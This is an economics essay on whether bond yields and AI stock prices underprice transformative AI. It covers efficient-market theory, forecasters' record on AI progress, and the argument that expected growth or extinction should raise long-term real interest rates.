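# Do financial markets underprice transformative AI? Efficient-market arguments and the evidence from bonds and AI stocks

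## What would it mean for markets to underprice AI progress?

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy, or to endanger humanity, within years or a few decades. The prices investors pay for thirty-year government bonds or shares in technology companies depend on what they expect, so one can try to infer their expectations from prices and compare them with the researchers' forecasts. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish did this with long-term interest rates. They argued that rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon. Because rates were low, they argued that either advanced AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

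An asset is underpriced when it sells for less than it is worth given the information available at the time. People use the claim that markets underprice AI progress to mean at least three different things, and testing any of them requires a theory of how prices form.

Whether markets underprice transformative AI also depends on what counts as transformative. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, define it as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, mainly through what people can consume or through the risk of human extinction. This definition includes catastrophes as well as booms, but excludes an AI business that makes its owners rich and leaves everyone else about where they were. Chow and colleagues define it as a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Caleb Maresca, in an abstract that appears in Marginal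 Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), defines it as AI able to automate most human labour. These definitions mostly cover the same futures. The first suits a discussion of prices best, because AI would affect the price of something unrelated to AI, such as a government bond, through consumption and survival.

### Prices as discounted expectations

A share or a bond is a claim on future payments. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, a survey of the work that won Eugene Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, gives the standard formula for what such a claim should cost. List the possible futures. For each one, multiply its probability by the payment the asset makes there, and then by the value today of one dollar that arrives in that future. Add up the results:

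P = Σ π(s) · M(s) · X(s)

Here π(s) is the probability of future s, X(s) is the payment in that future, and M(s), which economists call the stochastic discount factor, is the value today of a dollar in that future. M is usually below one because people prefer money now to money later. It is lower still in futures where people are rich, since an extra dollar matters less to them. The discount rate summarizes M as the annual rate at which investors mark down future money. With a safe interest rate of 2% after inflation, a guaranteed dollar next year is worth 1/1.02 today, or about 98 cents.

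Bonds are the easiest case because the payment is the same whatever happens. A zero-coupon bond pays a fixed sum on a fixed date and nothing before. Suppose one pays $100 in thirty years. A buyer who gets it for $41.20 and holds it to the end earns 3% a year, which is the bond's yield. If other buyers bid the price up to $55.21, anyone who buys at the new price earns only 2%, because the final payment has not changed. A higher price therefore means a lower yield. For long-term bonds, a small change in yield means a large change in price. Finance writers count yield changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, and a fall of 10 basis points, from 3% to 2.9%, raises this bond's price by about 3%. Ordinary bonds also pay interest along the way, but their prices and yields still move in opposite directions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin*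 on the subject gives the example of a $1,000 ten-year bond paying 3%. A year later, it sells for about $1,082 if market rates have fallen to 2%, and for about $925 if they have risen to 4%.

Most government bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so their yields combine the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, with the inflation investors expect. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, mostly remove expected inflation from the yield. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page, the government adjusts the principal (the sum it owes at the end) in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate on the adjusted amount. If consumer prices rise 10%, a $1,000 principal becomes $1,100 and the interest payments grow with it. The TIPS yield is therefore a real interest rate, and it can be negative when buyers want safety badly enough.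 It is an imperfect measure because, as Chow and colleagues note, TIPS yields also depend on the risks investors want compensation for and how easily they can resell the bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi chose to look at government bonds when studying AI because the bonds pay the same whether or not AI succeeds. When the price of a safe bond moves, the payment hasn't changed, so investors must be valuing future dollars differently. A share price can move because investors expect different profits, value future dollars differently, or both.

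### One price, several beliefs

Suppose a share will be worth $400 if AI transforms the economy and $100 if it doesn't, and the share trades at $130. What probability do investors give to AI transforming the economy?

If a dollar counts the same in both futures, the price is the probability-weighted average of the two payoffs, so 100(1 − p) + 400p = 130 and p = 10%. But people in the transformed economy may be so much richer that a dollar there is worth only half as much to them. The $400 then counts as $200 to today's buyer, so 100(1 − p) + 200p = 130 and p = 30%.

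The adjustment can also go the other way. Someone who expects AI to take their job might treat AI shares as insurance and value a dollar more in the AI future than in the ordinary one. If they value it one and a half times as much, the same $130 implies only 6%.

| Value of a dollar in the AI future (ordinary future = $1) | Probability of the AI future, from a share price of $130 | Price of a safe bond paying $1 in both futures |
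| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | 10% | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | 30% | $0.85 |
| $1.50 | 6% | $1.03 |

So a share price alone is not enough to determine how likely investors think the AI future is. A second price helps, as the last column shows. Someone who saw the share at $130 and the bond at 85 cents could rule out the first and third rows. If the bond instead sold for a full dollar, and a dollar in the AI future were still worth half of one in the ordinary future, the two prices together would imply about an 18% chance of the AI future. Real markets have far more than two futures and two unknowns, so this method narrows down investors' beliefs less in practice.

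Extinction needs separate treatment because nobody will be around to spend the money, so Andrews and Farboodi set the value of a dollar in that future to zero. Adding a 10% chance of extinction to the first row of the table, and shrinking the other probabilities in proportion, lowers the share price from $130 to $117 and the bond price from $1.00 to $0.90. The share still costs 130 times as much as the bond, so comparing AI shares with safe bonds that pay out at the same date cannot show how likely investors think extinction is. Only the level of prices can reflect that, and it also depends on everything else that affects interest rates.

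### The efficient-market hypothesis and its catch

The case for deferring to prices goes back to Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The efficient-market hypothesis relies on competition between traders. If a signal shows that an asset is worth more than its price, traders who notice will buy until the price catches up, and after that nobody can reliably profit from the signal.

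Fama sorted the tests by the kind of information involved:

- Weak form: past prices. Studying the chart of a chipmaker's share price should not help anyone beat the market.
- Semi-strong form: everything public, such as earnings announcements or, in the AI case, published benchmark scores and model releases.
- Strong form: all information, including what only insiders have. Staff who have seen an unreleased model's test results would be unable to profit from them.

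He found no important evidence against the first two and limited evidence against the third, but he called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. The strong form has fared worst. The economist John Cochrane points out in an essay for Chicago Booth that share prices usually jump when inside information comes out, which would not happen if prices already reflected it.

Most arguments for short AI timelines rest on public material, so anyone who bets on them is betting against the semi-strong form of market efficiency, which holds that prices already reflect public information. Private information may give a real edge for a while to employees of AI companies and to the outside experts who, as Andrews and Farboodi mention, got access to some models before release. Fama counted disagreement among investors as evidence of inefficiency only if some of them can consistently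 make better evaluations of the information than those reflected in prices. Even those investors may face costs and risks that stop them from correcting prices.

Nobody can test market efficiency by itself. Fama said in 1970 that the claim that prices "fully reflect" available information has no testable content until someone specifies how prices form. A test that fails may have failed because that specification was wrong, which is known as the joint hypothesis problem. In an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that you can't say prices reflect the information unless you take a stance on what the price should be.

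Suppose an analyst knows that the true probability of the AI future is 30%. If she thinks a dollar counts the same in both futures, she will conclude that the $130 share should cost $190, so investors have underpriced it by $60. If she thinks a dollar in the AI future is worth half as much as one in the other future, she will conclude from the same data that $130 is exactly right.

An apparent mispricing of AI may instead reflect a flaw in the model used to judge prices. Chow and colleagues (2023) offered two readings of interest rates, that AI timelines are long or that prices are wrong. Both assume a standard formula linking interest rates to expected growth, which a critic can reject. Similarly, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) argues that an AI stock can look expensive because investors have mispriced it or because the analyst's model omits growth options, the value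 of businesses the company might enter later. I don't think this makes the evidence worthless, but it affects how much weight each test deserves. Any sensible model predicts only a small return over a few days, so a flawed model is unlikely to explain a large price move around a news event, whereas over thirty years the choice of model can affect the result more than everything else.

### Three claims that people run together

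The claim that markets underprice AI could mean that investors give too little probability to transformative AI by, say, 2045. Long-term bonds provide the most direct evidence on this. The claim could instead be that AI shares are priced too low or too high for the profits their companies will earn, or that investors misjudge news, such as a new model or a cheap competitor, and move prices too far or not far enough.

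A mistake about one of these does not imply a mistake in the same direction about the others. Wang and Chen give the example of the dot-com boom. The internet did become central to the economy, but many internet companies of the late 1990s sold for far more than their eventual cash flows could justify, so people who were right about the technology lost money on the shares.

All three errors can affect the $130 share at once. Suppose a dollar is worth the same whether or not transformative AI arrives. Investors put the odds of transformative AI at 10% when the evidence warrants 20%, so their long-run odds are too low. They also assume that this company will be worth $400 if it arrives, when competition would in fact leave it at $150. The right price is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = $110, so the share is overpriced at $130. Then a rival releases a cheaper model. The news justifies lowering the $150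 to $140, which reduces the right price to $108. Investors panic, decide that the company will gain nothing from AI, and sell until the share costs $100. That is an overreaction, a larger move than the news warrants, and the price should later recover to about $108 without further news. Investors underestimate the odds of transformative AI throughout, but someone who bought at $130 for that reason alone would have overpaid.

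Some writers treat the claims as one. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and share prices together to infer how likely investors think transformative AGI is. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The appendix argues that if transformative AGI were coming, interest rates would be high, shares in AI companies would be expensive, and shares in companies that AI could replace would be cheap. Share prices are the weaker part of this test. Chow and colleagues point out that high share prices for chipmakers could reflect only the hope that AI will go well, not the fear that it will go badly. Even a good outcome, they add, could lower share prices by raising the rate at which investors discount future profits.

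### Why a later rise doesn't prove earlier underpricing

The $130 share could have been correctly priced even if AI does transform the economy and the share goes to $400. If the true probability of that was 10%, $130 was the right price, because the holder had a 10% chance of gaining $270 and a 90% chance of losing $30, for an average gain of zero. Cochrane makes the same point about crashes in the Chicago Booth essay, arguing that an efficient market does not have to be clairvoyant and that a fall nobody could have predicted is no evidence against it.

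The rise is still some evidence of underpricing. A $400 outcome is three times as likely if its true probability was 30% as if it was 10%. An observer who began undecided between those two probabilities, and who values a dollar the same in both futures, should move from even odds to three to one in favour of underpricing, which is a sizeable update but well short of proof.

High average returns would not settle the question either. In the earlier case, where the probability really is 30% and a dollar in the AI future is worth half as much, buyers pay $130 and receive $190 on average. That is a gain of 46%, yet nothing is mispriced. Safe bonds at 85 cents return about 18%, and the rest of the gain compensates buyers for holding an asset that pays most when they need money least.

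To show that a price was too low, one has to show that information available at the time justified a higher value, under a defensible view of what future dollars were worth. The most convincing evidence would be a method that repeatedly beat the market on many separate bets. Investors can build such a record by betting on AI news, which arrives every few weeks, but not by betting on the arrival of transformative AI, which would happen at most once.

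## Why might market prices be a better guide than AI forecasters?

Defenders of the efficient-market hypothesis claim that trading rewards people for being right, gives more influence to those who have been right, and pools knowledge that no single person holds. The hypothesis therefore does not require investors to know more about AI than the people who study it. Forecasters have a published record, which investors mostly lack, and in 2025 and 2026 that record showed large mistakes about AI.

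### Incentives, selection and pooling

Traders can make far more money from being right about AI than entrants in forecasting contests can. The human entrants in a recent Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, shared a $5,000 prize, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that if long-term rates were three percentage points too low because of a mistake about AI, that mistake would be worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. The average Treasury bond loses about 4% of its value for each point that rates rise, so a three-point rise would take 12%, or about $2 trillion, off the $17 trillion in private hands. Slightly more than half of that loss, or about $1 trillion, would come from bonds with over ten years to run. Nobody could collect the whole sum, because prices would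 move as they traded, but a small fraction of it would pay for a lot of research.

Market prices also come to reflect the beliefs of accurate forecasters more heavily over time, because those forecasters gain wealth. Suppose two equally rich groups of investors bet on a long series of events. One group gives each event a 60% chance, the other gives it 40%, and the events happen 60% of the time. Everyone splits their money between yes and no in proportion to their beliefs. A claim that pays $1 if the event happens then starts at 50 cents, the average belief weighted by wealth. Each time an event happens, the first group's wealth grows by half relative to the second group's, and each time one doesn't, it shrinks by a third. After 50 bets, 30 of them on events that happened, the first group is about 58 times as rich as the second, and the price is close to 60 cents.

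After a single bet, the better-informed group holds 60% of the money if the event happens and 40% if it doesn't, so one bet doesn't reliably move money to that group. The arrival of transformative AI is a single bet. Before it arrives, investors who are right about it can gain influence only through related bets, for example on chipmakers, and those bets can pay off for reasons unrelated to transformative AI.

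Pooling works because mistakes cancel. If 100 investors each misjudge a share's value by about $20, and their errors are independent, their average will be off by only about $2. In general the typical error of the average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the typical individual error, n is the number of investors and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.25, perhaps because everyone learned the same model of economic growth, the average is off by about $10, and a million more investors would barely improve it.

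### Markets that got there early

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, and a presidential commission took more than four months to report that a seal in a booster rocket had failed. *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reports that shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, fell nearly 12% on the day of the accident. Shares in the other three main contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell, each fell about 2 to 3%.

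In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND Corporation, used share prices to work out that American hydrogen bombs contained lithium, which was a secret at the time. RAND suppressed his paper. Newhard (2014), in *The Stock Market Speaks*, repeated the exercise and found that shares in Lithium Corporation of America rose 28% in March, the month of the first test in the series, and 461% over the whole year. Chow and colleagues write that lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the tests were announced, which makes the rise sound faster than it was.

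These cases are famous because the market was right, and a market choosing at random among the four contractors would have picked Thiokol a quarter of the time. In both cases, somebody also already knew or strongly suspected the answer. Thiokol's engineers had warned about the seals the night before the launch. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether AI will transform the economy by 2045.

*Orange Juice and Weather* (Roll, 1984) tested market prices against professional weather forecasts. Most American oranges for juice grew in central Florida, where a freeze could ruin the crop. Roll found that movements in orange juice futures, which are contracts to buy juice later at a price fixed today, helped predict the errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts, so the price reflected information the official forecast had missed. But weather accounted for only a small part of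 the movement in the price, and Roll could not explain most of the rest.

Markets often improve only a little on a simple formula, but Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that the figures undersell them. It cites a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and his co-authors, which found that prediction markets beat basic statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. In sports, the gain from switching to the market was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' win-loss records, which the post considers a lot because leagues work hard to keep results uncertain.

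### Why prices can't contain everything

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz describe a paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected all information, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could get its results free by looking at the price. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no useful information, and a single investor who did the research could make a fortune.

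In their model, investors can pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's value. The rest see only the price. The supply of the asset varies at random, so those who see only the price can't tell whether it is high because of good news or because few shares are for sale. Investors keep paying for research until it no longer makes them better off. At that point

Var(value | price) = e^(2ac) × Var(value | research)

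where a measures how much investors dislike risk and Var is the variance, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. If ac is 0.05, those who rely on the price face about 11% more variance than those who did the research. If ac is 0.5, they face nearly three times as much. Prices are therefore wrong by an amount that depends on what it costs to find out, and the people who correct them earn a return for their trouble.

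Hindustan Times reports what look like returns of this kind. The company FutureSearch, which bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI forecaster disagrees with the price, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. A developer at another firm had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and is a poor guide to what a typical bettor could expect. Kalshi is also much smaller than the Treasury market, where a correct opinion can earn far more.

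Anyone can read a published benchmark score, so the model gives little reason to expect investors to miss it. Information inside AI companies is much harder to get. METR, which evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic to study how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) He says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted some of the findings most relevant to the risk. Before publication, an outside investor could hardly have bought this information at any price.

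### Early 2020

The Chinese government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and a week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nevertheless closed at a record high on 19 February. It then fell 34% by 23 March.

The case that the February price was wrong is fairly strong, because the relevant facts were public. Epidemiologists had already estimated that each infected person passed the virus to more than two others. If the evidence justified even a 30% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by a third, prices should have been about 10% lower than without the virus. A record high is hard to reconcile with that unless other news was remarkably good. But the index was back at a record by August, with a great deal of help from governments and central banks, so the March price may also have been wrong.

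Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, found that stocks of companies that traded heavily with China did worse than others in the early weeks of the outbreak. Investors quickly priced disrupted supply chains, a familiar problem, but were slow to price a pandemic at home.

AI looks more like the pandemic than like the Challenger accident. It has no close precedent, the data are public, and the people who raised the alarm did so largely by extending a growth curve. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes AI forecasters' success to taking such curves seriously "even if they sound sci-fi". Few professional analysts model transformative AI, and those who do may hold too little capital to move prices. Economists and technologists also start from different assumptions. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree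 on AI?* (2026), they stayed far apart on AI's economic impact even when they had an incentive to find common ground. If most investors think like the economists, they will tend to make the same errors, and pooling their views won't remove them.

The weak point of the comparison with COVID-19 is that investors were slow to react to the pandemic for about four weeks, whereas they have watched AI closely for years and have had time to consult specialists. Anyone who blames the slow spread of specialist knowledge has to explain why it is still spreading. One possible answer is that investors focus mostly on the next few years of profits. Another is that illness and lockdowns in Europe and America made the pandemic impossible to ignore, while the equivalent for AI, a visible jump in growth or unemployment, might come late.

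There is also little evidence about how well market prices predict events decades ahead. The Challenger and orange juice cases concern hours or days. Chow and colleagues, who favour trusting markets, list testing markets' long-horizon forecasts as future work. There is little evidence about forecasters over decades either. An impressive result from a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, covers less than a year. The study found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

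### How forecasters have done on AI

Until recently, the evidence did not show that forecasters were too cautious about AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older expert survey covering 32 AI milestones and judged it "just right" overall. An analysis of 64 Metaculus questions in 2021, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In the largest tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

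Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the last 18 months were different. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared published forecasts with outcomes up to October 2026. The forecasts came from his own March 2025 article, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined that August, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and the scenario *AI 2027*. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

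| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
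| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked the proof |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. At the low end, a model that goes from 2% to 4% has improved by about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%, because both scores double. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

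The scoring has weaknesses, some of which Todd acknowledges. He grades himself, and he says the numbers in his March 2025 article were not formal forecasts. Of his five formal forecasts for the panel, three fell within his stated range and two greatly underestimated progress. Five is a small sample, and the two misses are not fully independent, because both are benchmark scores, which tend to rise together when models improve. The results also depend on who made the forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group. That group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group was also nearly right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two others. Its only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where it expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

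Todd's favorable judgment of company leaders also depends on which of their statements he counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions and found that only one of the five already settled had come true, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. These five predictions are no fairer a sample than Todd's, but a reader who saw only the ledger would think the industry had a serious hype problem.

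Nardo adds that AI forecasters' good record is mostly about technology. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest 2024 training run. But it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as described. Long-run asset prices depend on politics as well as technology, since governments can slow AI down, tax it or go to war over it.

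### Capability without disruption

Richard Hanania, a political writer, argued in November 2026 that people in the AI industry had made two separate predictions. He thinks they were clearly right that AI would improve very fast, but they also said it would transform the world, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are. He finds the second prediction's failure so far more puzzling because the first succeeded. His *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* describes a split between people who think AI is a normal technology and look at market indicators, and people who expect it to remake or destroy the world and listen to the industry. He quotes a critic's reply that measures of capability are growing exponentially and imply very short timelines.

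Several researchers attribute the gap to steps that AI doesn't speed up. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics says in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials. He expects an effect as big as the industrial revolution's, but not the growth rates that people in Silicon Valley predict. Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that demand for maths consulting is too small for superhuman mathematicians to make the world rich, and doubts that skill at maths and coding will carry over to most jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, say that better AI leads to social change through a long causal chain, and that the effects appear only once people use the systems.

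The benchmarks may also exaggerate capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's estimates of the length of task AI can complete with data OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. He found that real research tasks were messier than benchmark tasks, and that the ones AI could manage were much shorter than METR estimated. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

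Two of the economic measures in Todd's evidence, revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI, also beat the forecasts. But they are small relative to the economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the lack of one is evidence against the bolder industry predictions but hardly against theirs.

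### Do past underestimates show that prices are wrong?

The superforecasters and AI researchers who underestimated AI were not setting bond prices. Their mistakes are evidence about investors only if investors made the same ones. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody trades a security whose payout depends on a FrontierMath score. Even if investors were too pessimistic about AI progress in early 2025, they may have adjusted their expectations since, as Todd did.

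The stronger argument is that the errors went mostly in one direction. Good forecasts should miss high about as often as low. If investors are still relying on the old, slower trend, prices now reflect too low an estimate of AI capabilities, which would matter for the long-term interest rates that Chow and colleagues used as their test. But better AI affects the price of a safe bond only if it changes consumption or survival.

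Suppose someone in early 2025 gave a 40% chance that AI able to do most human work would exist by 2045, and a 50% chance that, if it did, it would have transformed the economy by then. Together these imply a 20% chance of an AI-driven economic transformation. After seeing the benchmark results, they double the first number to 80%. If they also halve the second to 25% because the economic effects are missing, the chance is still 20%, and they have no reason to expect interest rates to change. Halving seems too harsh, because few careful forecasters expected large effects this early. If they cut the second number only to 40%, the chance rises to 32%. So the benchmark surprises are some reason to raise the odds of transformation, but someone who believes in Garicano's bottlenecks should raise them much less than someone who doesn't. Whether prices are too low depends on whether investors have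 already made the same adjustment.

Hanania's distinction is less persuasive against the fear that AI could kill everyone. A dangerous system would not first have to raise productivity in hospitals or get through clinical trials. Fast progress in coding, cybersecurity and AI research may matter more for that risk than GDP, so a long delay in economic growth would offer little reassurance.

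## What do long-term real interest rates say about transformative AI?

Long-term real interest rates are the closest thing to a market forecast of transformative AI, because expecting either enormous wealth or human extinction should push them up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 essay and reworked it that November as an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. A 2026 version is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. The 2023 paper considers AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or wipes out humanity, and the argument is strongest for AI that extreme.

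### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

Someone who lends $100 for a year gives up $100 of spending now and gets $100 plus interest later, so her decision to lend depends on how much she will value the money later. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends. If her spending rises by 30%, an extra dollar is worth 1/1.3, or about 77%, as much to her.

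If a lender expects her spending to grow by 2% in an ordinary year, she needs 2% interest to make up for being richer when the loan is repaid. She is also a little impatient and wants another 1% for waiting, so she needs an interest rate of about 3% (1.02 × 1.01 ≈ 1.03). If she expects her spending to grow by 30%, she needs about 31% (1.30 × 1.01 ≈ 1.31). At any lower rate, she would rather spend the money now or borrow against her future wealth.

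If most investors come to expect 30% growth, more people will want to borrow at the current real interest rate and fewer will want to lend, so the rate has to rise until lending matches borrowing. In the simplest models, where society can't shift consumption from one year to another, it rises to 31%.

A risk of extinction also raises the interest rate she requires. Suppose growth stays at 2%, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the year. The repayment is worth nothing to her if that happens, so to make the loan worthwhile she needs to get back 1.03/0.9, or about 1.14, times what she lent, which is about 14% interest.

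People who expect to survive a disaster but be poor want to save more, and Chow and colleagues note that economists think such risks lower real rates. The risk of a war or depression brought on by AI would therefore lower rates rather than raise them, as the risk of extinction would.

There is also little direct evidence that fear of extinction raises rates. The essay's literature review found essentially none, so it relies mostly on studies of individual life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies make it plausible that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how bond investors would react to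 a risk that threatened everyone at once.

### The formula

If the risk of death is a separate term, the formula in the Chow and colleagues paper is:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V

- r is the real interest rate over some period, per year.
- ρ is impatience, the rate at which people mark down the future simply because it is later.
- δ is the yearly risk of death, which here means the risk that everyone dies.
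- g is the average yearly growth of consumption per person.
- γ is the dislike of uneven consumption. The higher it is, the more people want to shift spending from rich years to poor ones.
- V is the variance of consumption growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

The paper's baseline sets γ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 1% per person then gives a real rate of 2%, which is close to the level in rich countries, according to the paper. Growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%.

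In September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's newest model had achieved AGI, Halperin offered a rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly a percentage point to real rates (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). This is the formula with γ set to 1. Economists usually put γ somewhere between 0.5 and 5, so an extra point of growth could add anything from half a point to five points. The choice of γ matters a lot if growth is 4%, but hardly at all if growth is 30%, because even the low end then implies rates that no rich country has seen in modern times.

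The last term lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. It is normally tiny: if growth typically differs from its average by 2 points and γ is 1, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. But if growth could easily be 10 points above or below its average and γ is 3, it lowers the rate by 4.5 points. So transformative AI could raise expected growth and still raise rates less than the simple rule predicts.

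In the paper, the link between growth and rates still holds when people face income risks they can't insure against. These risks lower rates but, in the benchmark case, don't change the effect of growth on rates. The link also holds when households ignore the future, as long as financial investors don't. There are exceptions, such as Maresca's model, in which rates fall while growth soars.

### Do real rates follow growth?

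The essay's main evidence was a set of charts showing that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The charts used yields on inflation-linked government bonds for the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Australia since 1995 and Canada since 1991.

Chow and colleagues fitted a line that predicts growth over the next decade from ten-year real interest rates. At the end of 2022, America's real rate of 1.6% implied growth of 2.6% a year, and Britain's rate of −0.2% implied 0.7%. That is about one percentage point of growth for each percentage point of interest, close to Halperin's rule. But the fit is loose, so a line that predicted rates from growth would have a slope below one. At a ten-year real yield of 1.9%, roughly its level in April 2026, the original line implies growth of about 2.9% a year, which is good but far from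 transformative.

The paper warned against taking the line seriously because the four countries' growth rates move together and the periods overlap heavily. British data for the 20-year comparison begin in 1986, so by 2022 they covered fewer than two separate 20-year periods.

The paper takes a more careful approach, using forecasts that Consensus Economics collected from professional forecasters in 89 countries over about 30 years. It calculates real rates by subtracting expected inflation and estimated default risk from each country's ten-year bond yield. It finds that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher, and that they tend to rise when forecasters raise their growth expectations. Rates also rise after bursts of patenting, which should raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. The main sample leaves out surveys in which growth expectations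 moved by more than half a point or real rates by more than three points. It reports that including these surveys doesn't change the direction of the results, and that most remain statistically significant.

Andrews and Farboodi, however, list five earlier studies that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates, and say that these used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Rachel and Smith (2017), in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, could attribute little if any of the fall in global real rates before the 2008 financial crisis to growth, because global growth was fairly steady while rates fell. But they thought weaker growth prospects played a part after the crisis.

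Chow and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to measurement. Researchers who start from ordinary bonds have to estimate investors' expected inflation, and many extrapolate from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have predicted 3.7% inflation for the coming year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error is large when the real rate is only about 2%.

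This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't refute Rachel and Smith's finding. Growth can raise real rates and still account for only a small part of their past changes, if ageing populations or a worldwide surge in saving had larger effects. The data also can't show how large the effect would be with transformative AI, because real rates in the four-country sample never went above 5%. The prediction that 30% growth would bring 31% interest rates comes from theory, and the historical evidence supports only the direction of the effect.

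### How far would investors' beliefs move a bond?

Chow and colleagues argued that the low long-term real interest rates of 2022 meant either that transformative AI was far off or that market prices were badly wrong. They said that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of zero to ten years. Anyone who disagreed could borrow at those low rates, for instance to fund AI safety work, or bet that rates would rise. How much the low rates should trouble someone who expects transformative AI soon depends on how confident they are.

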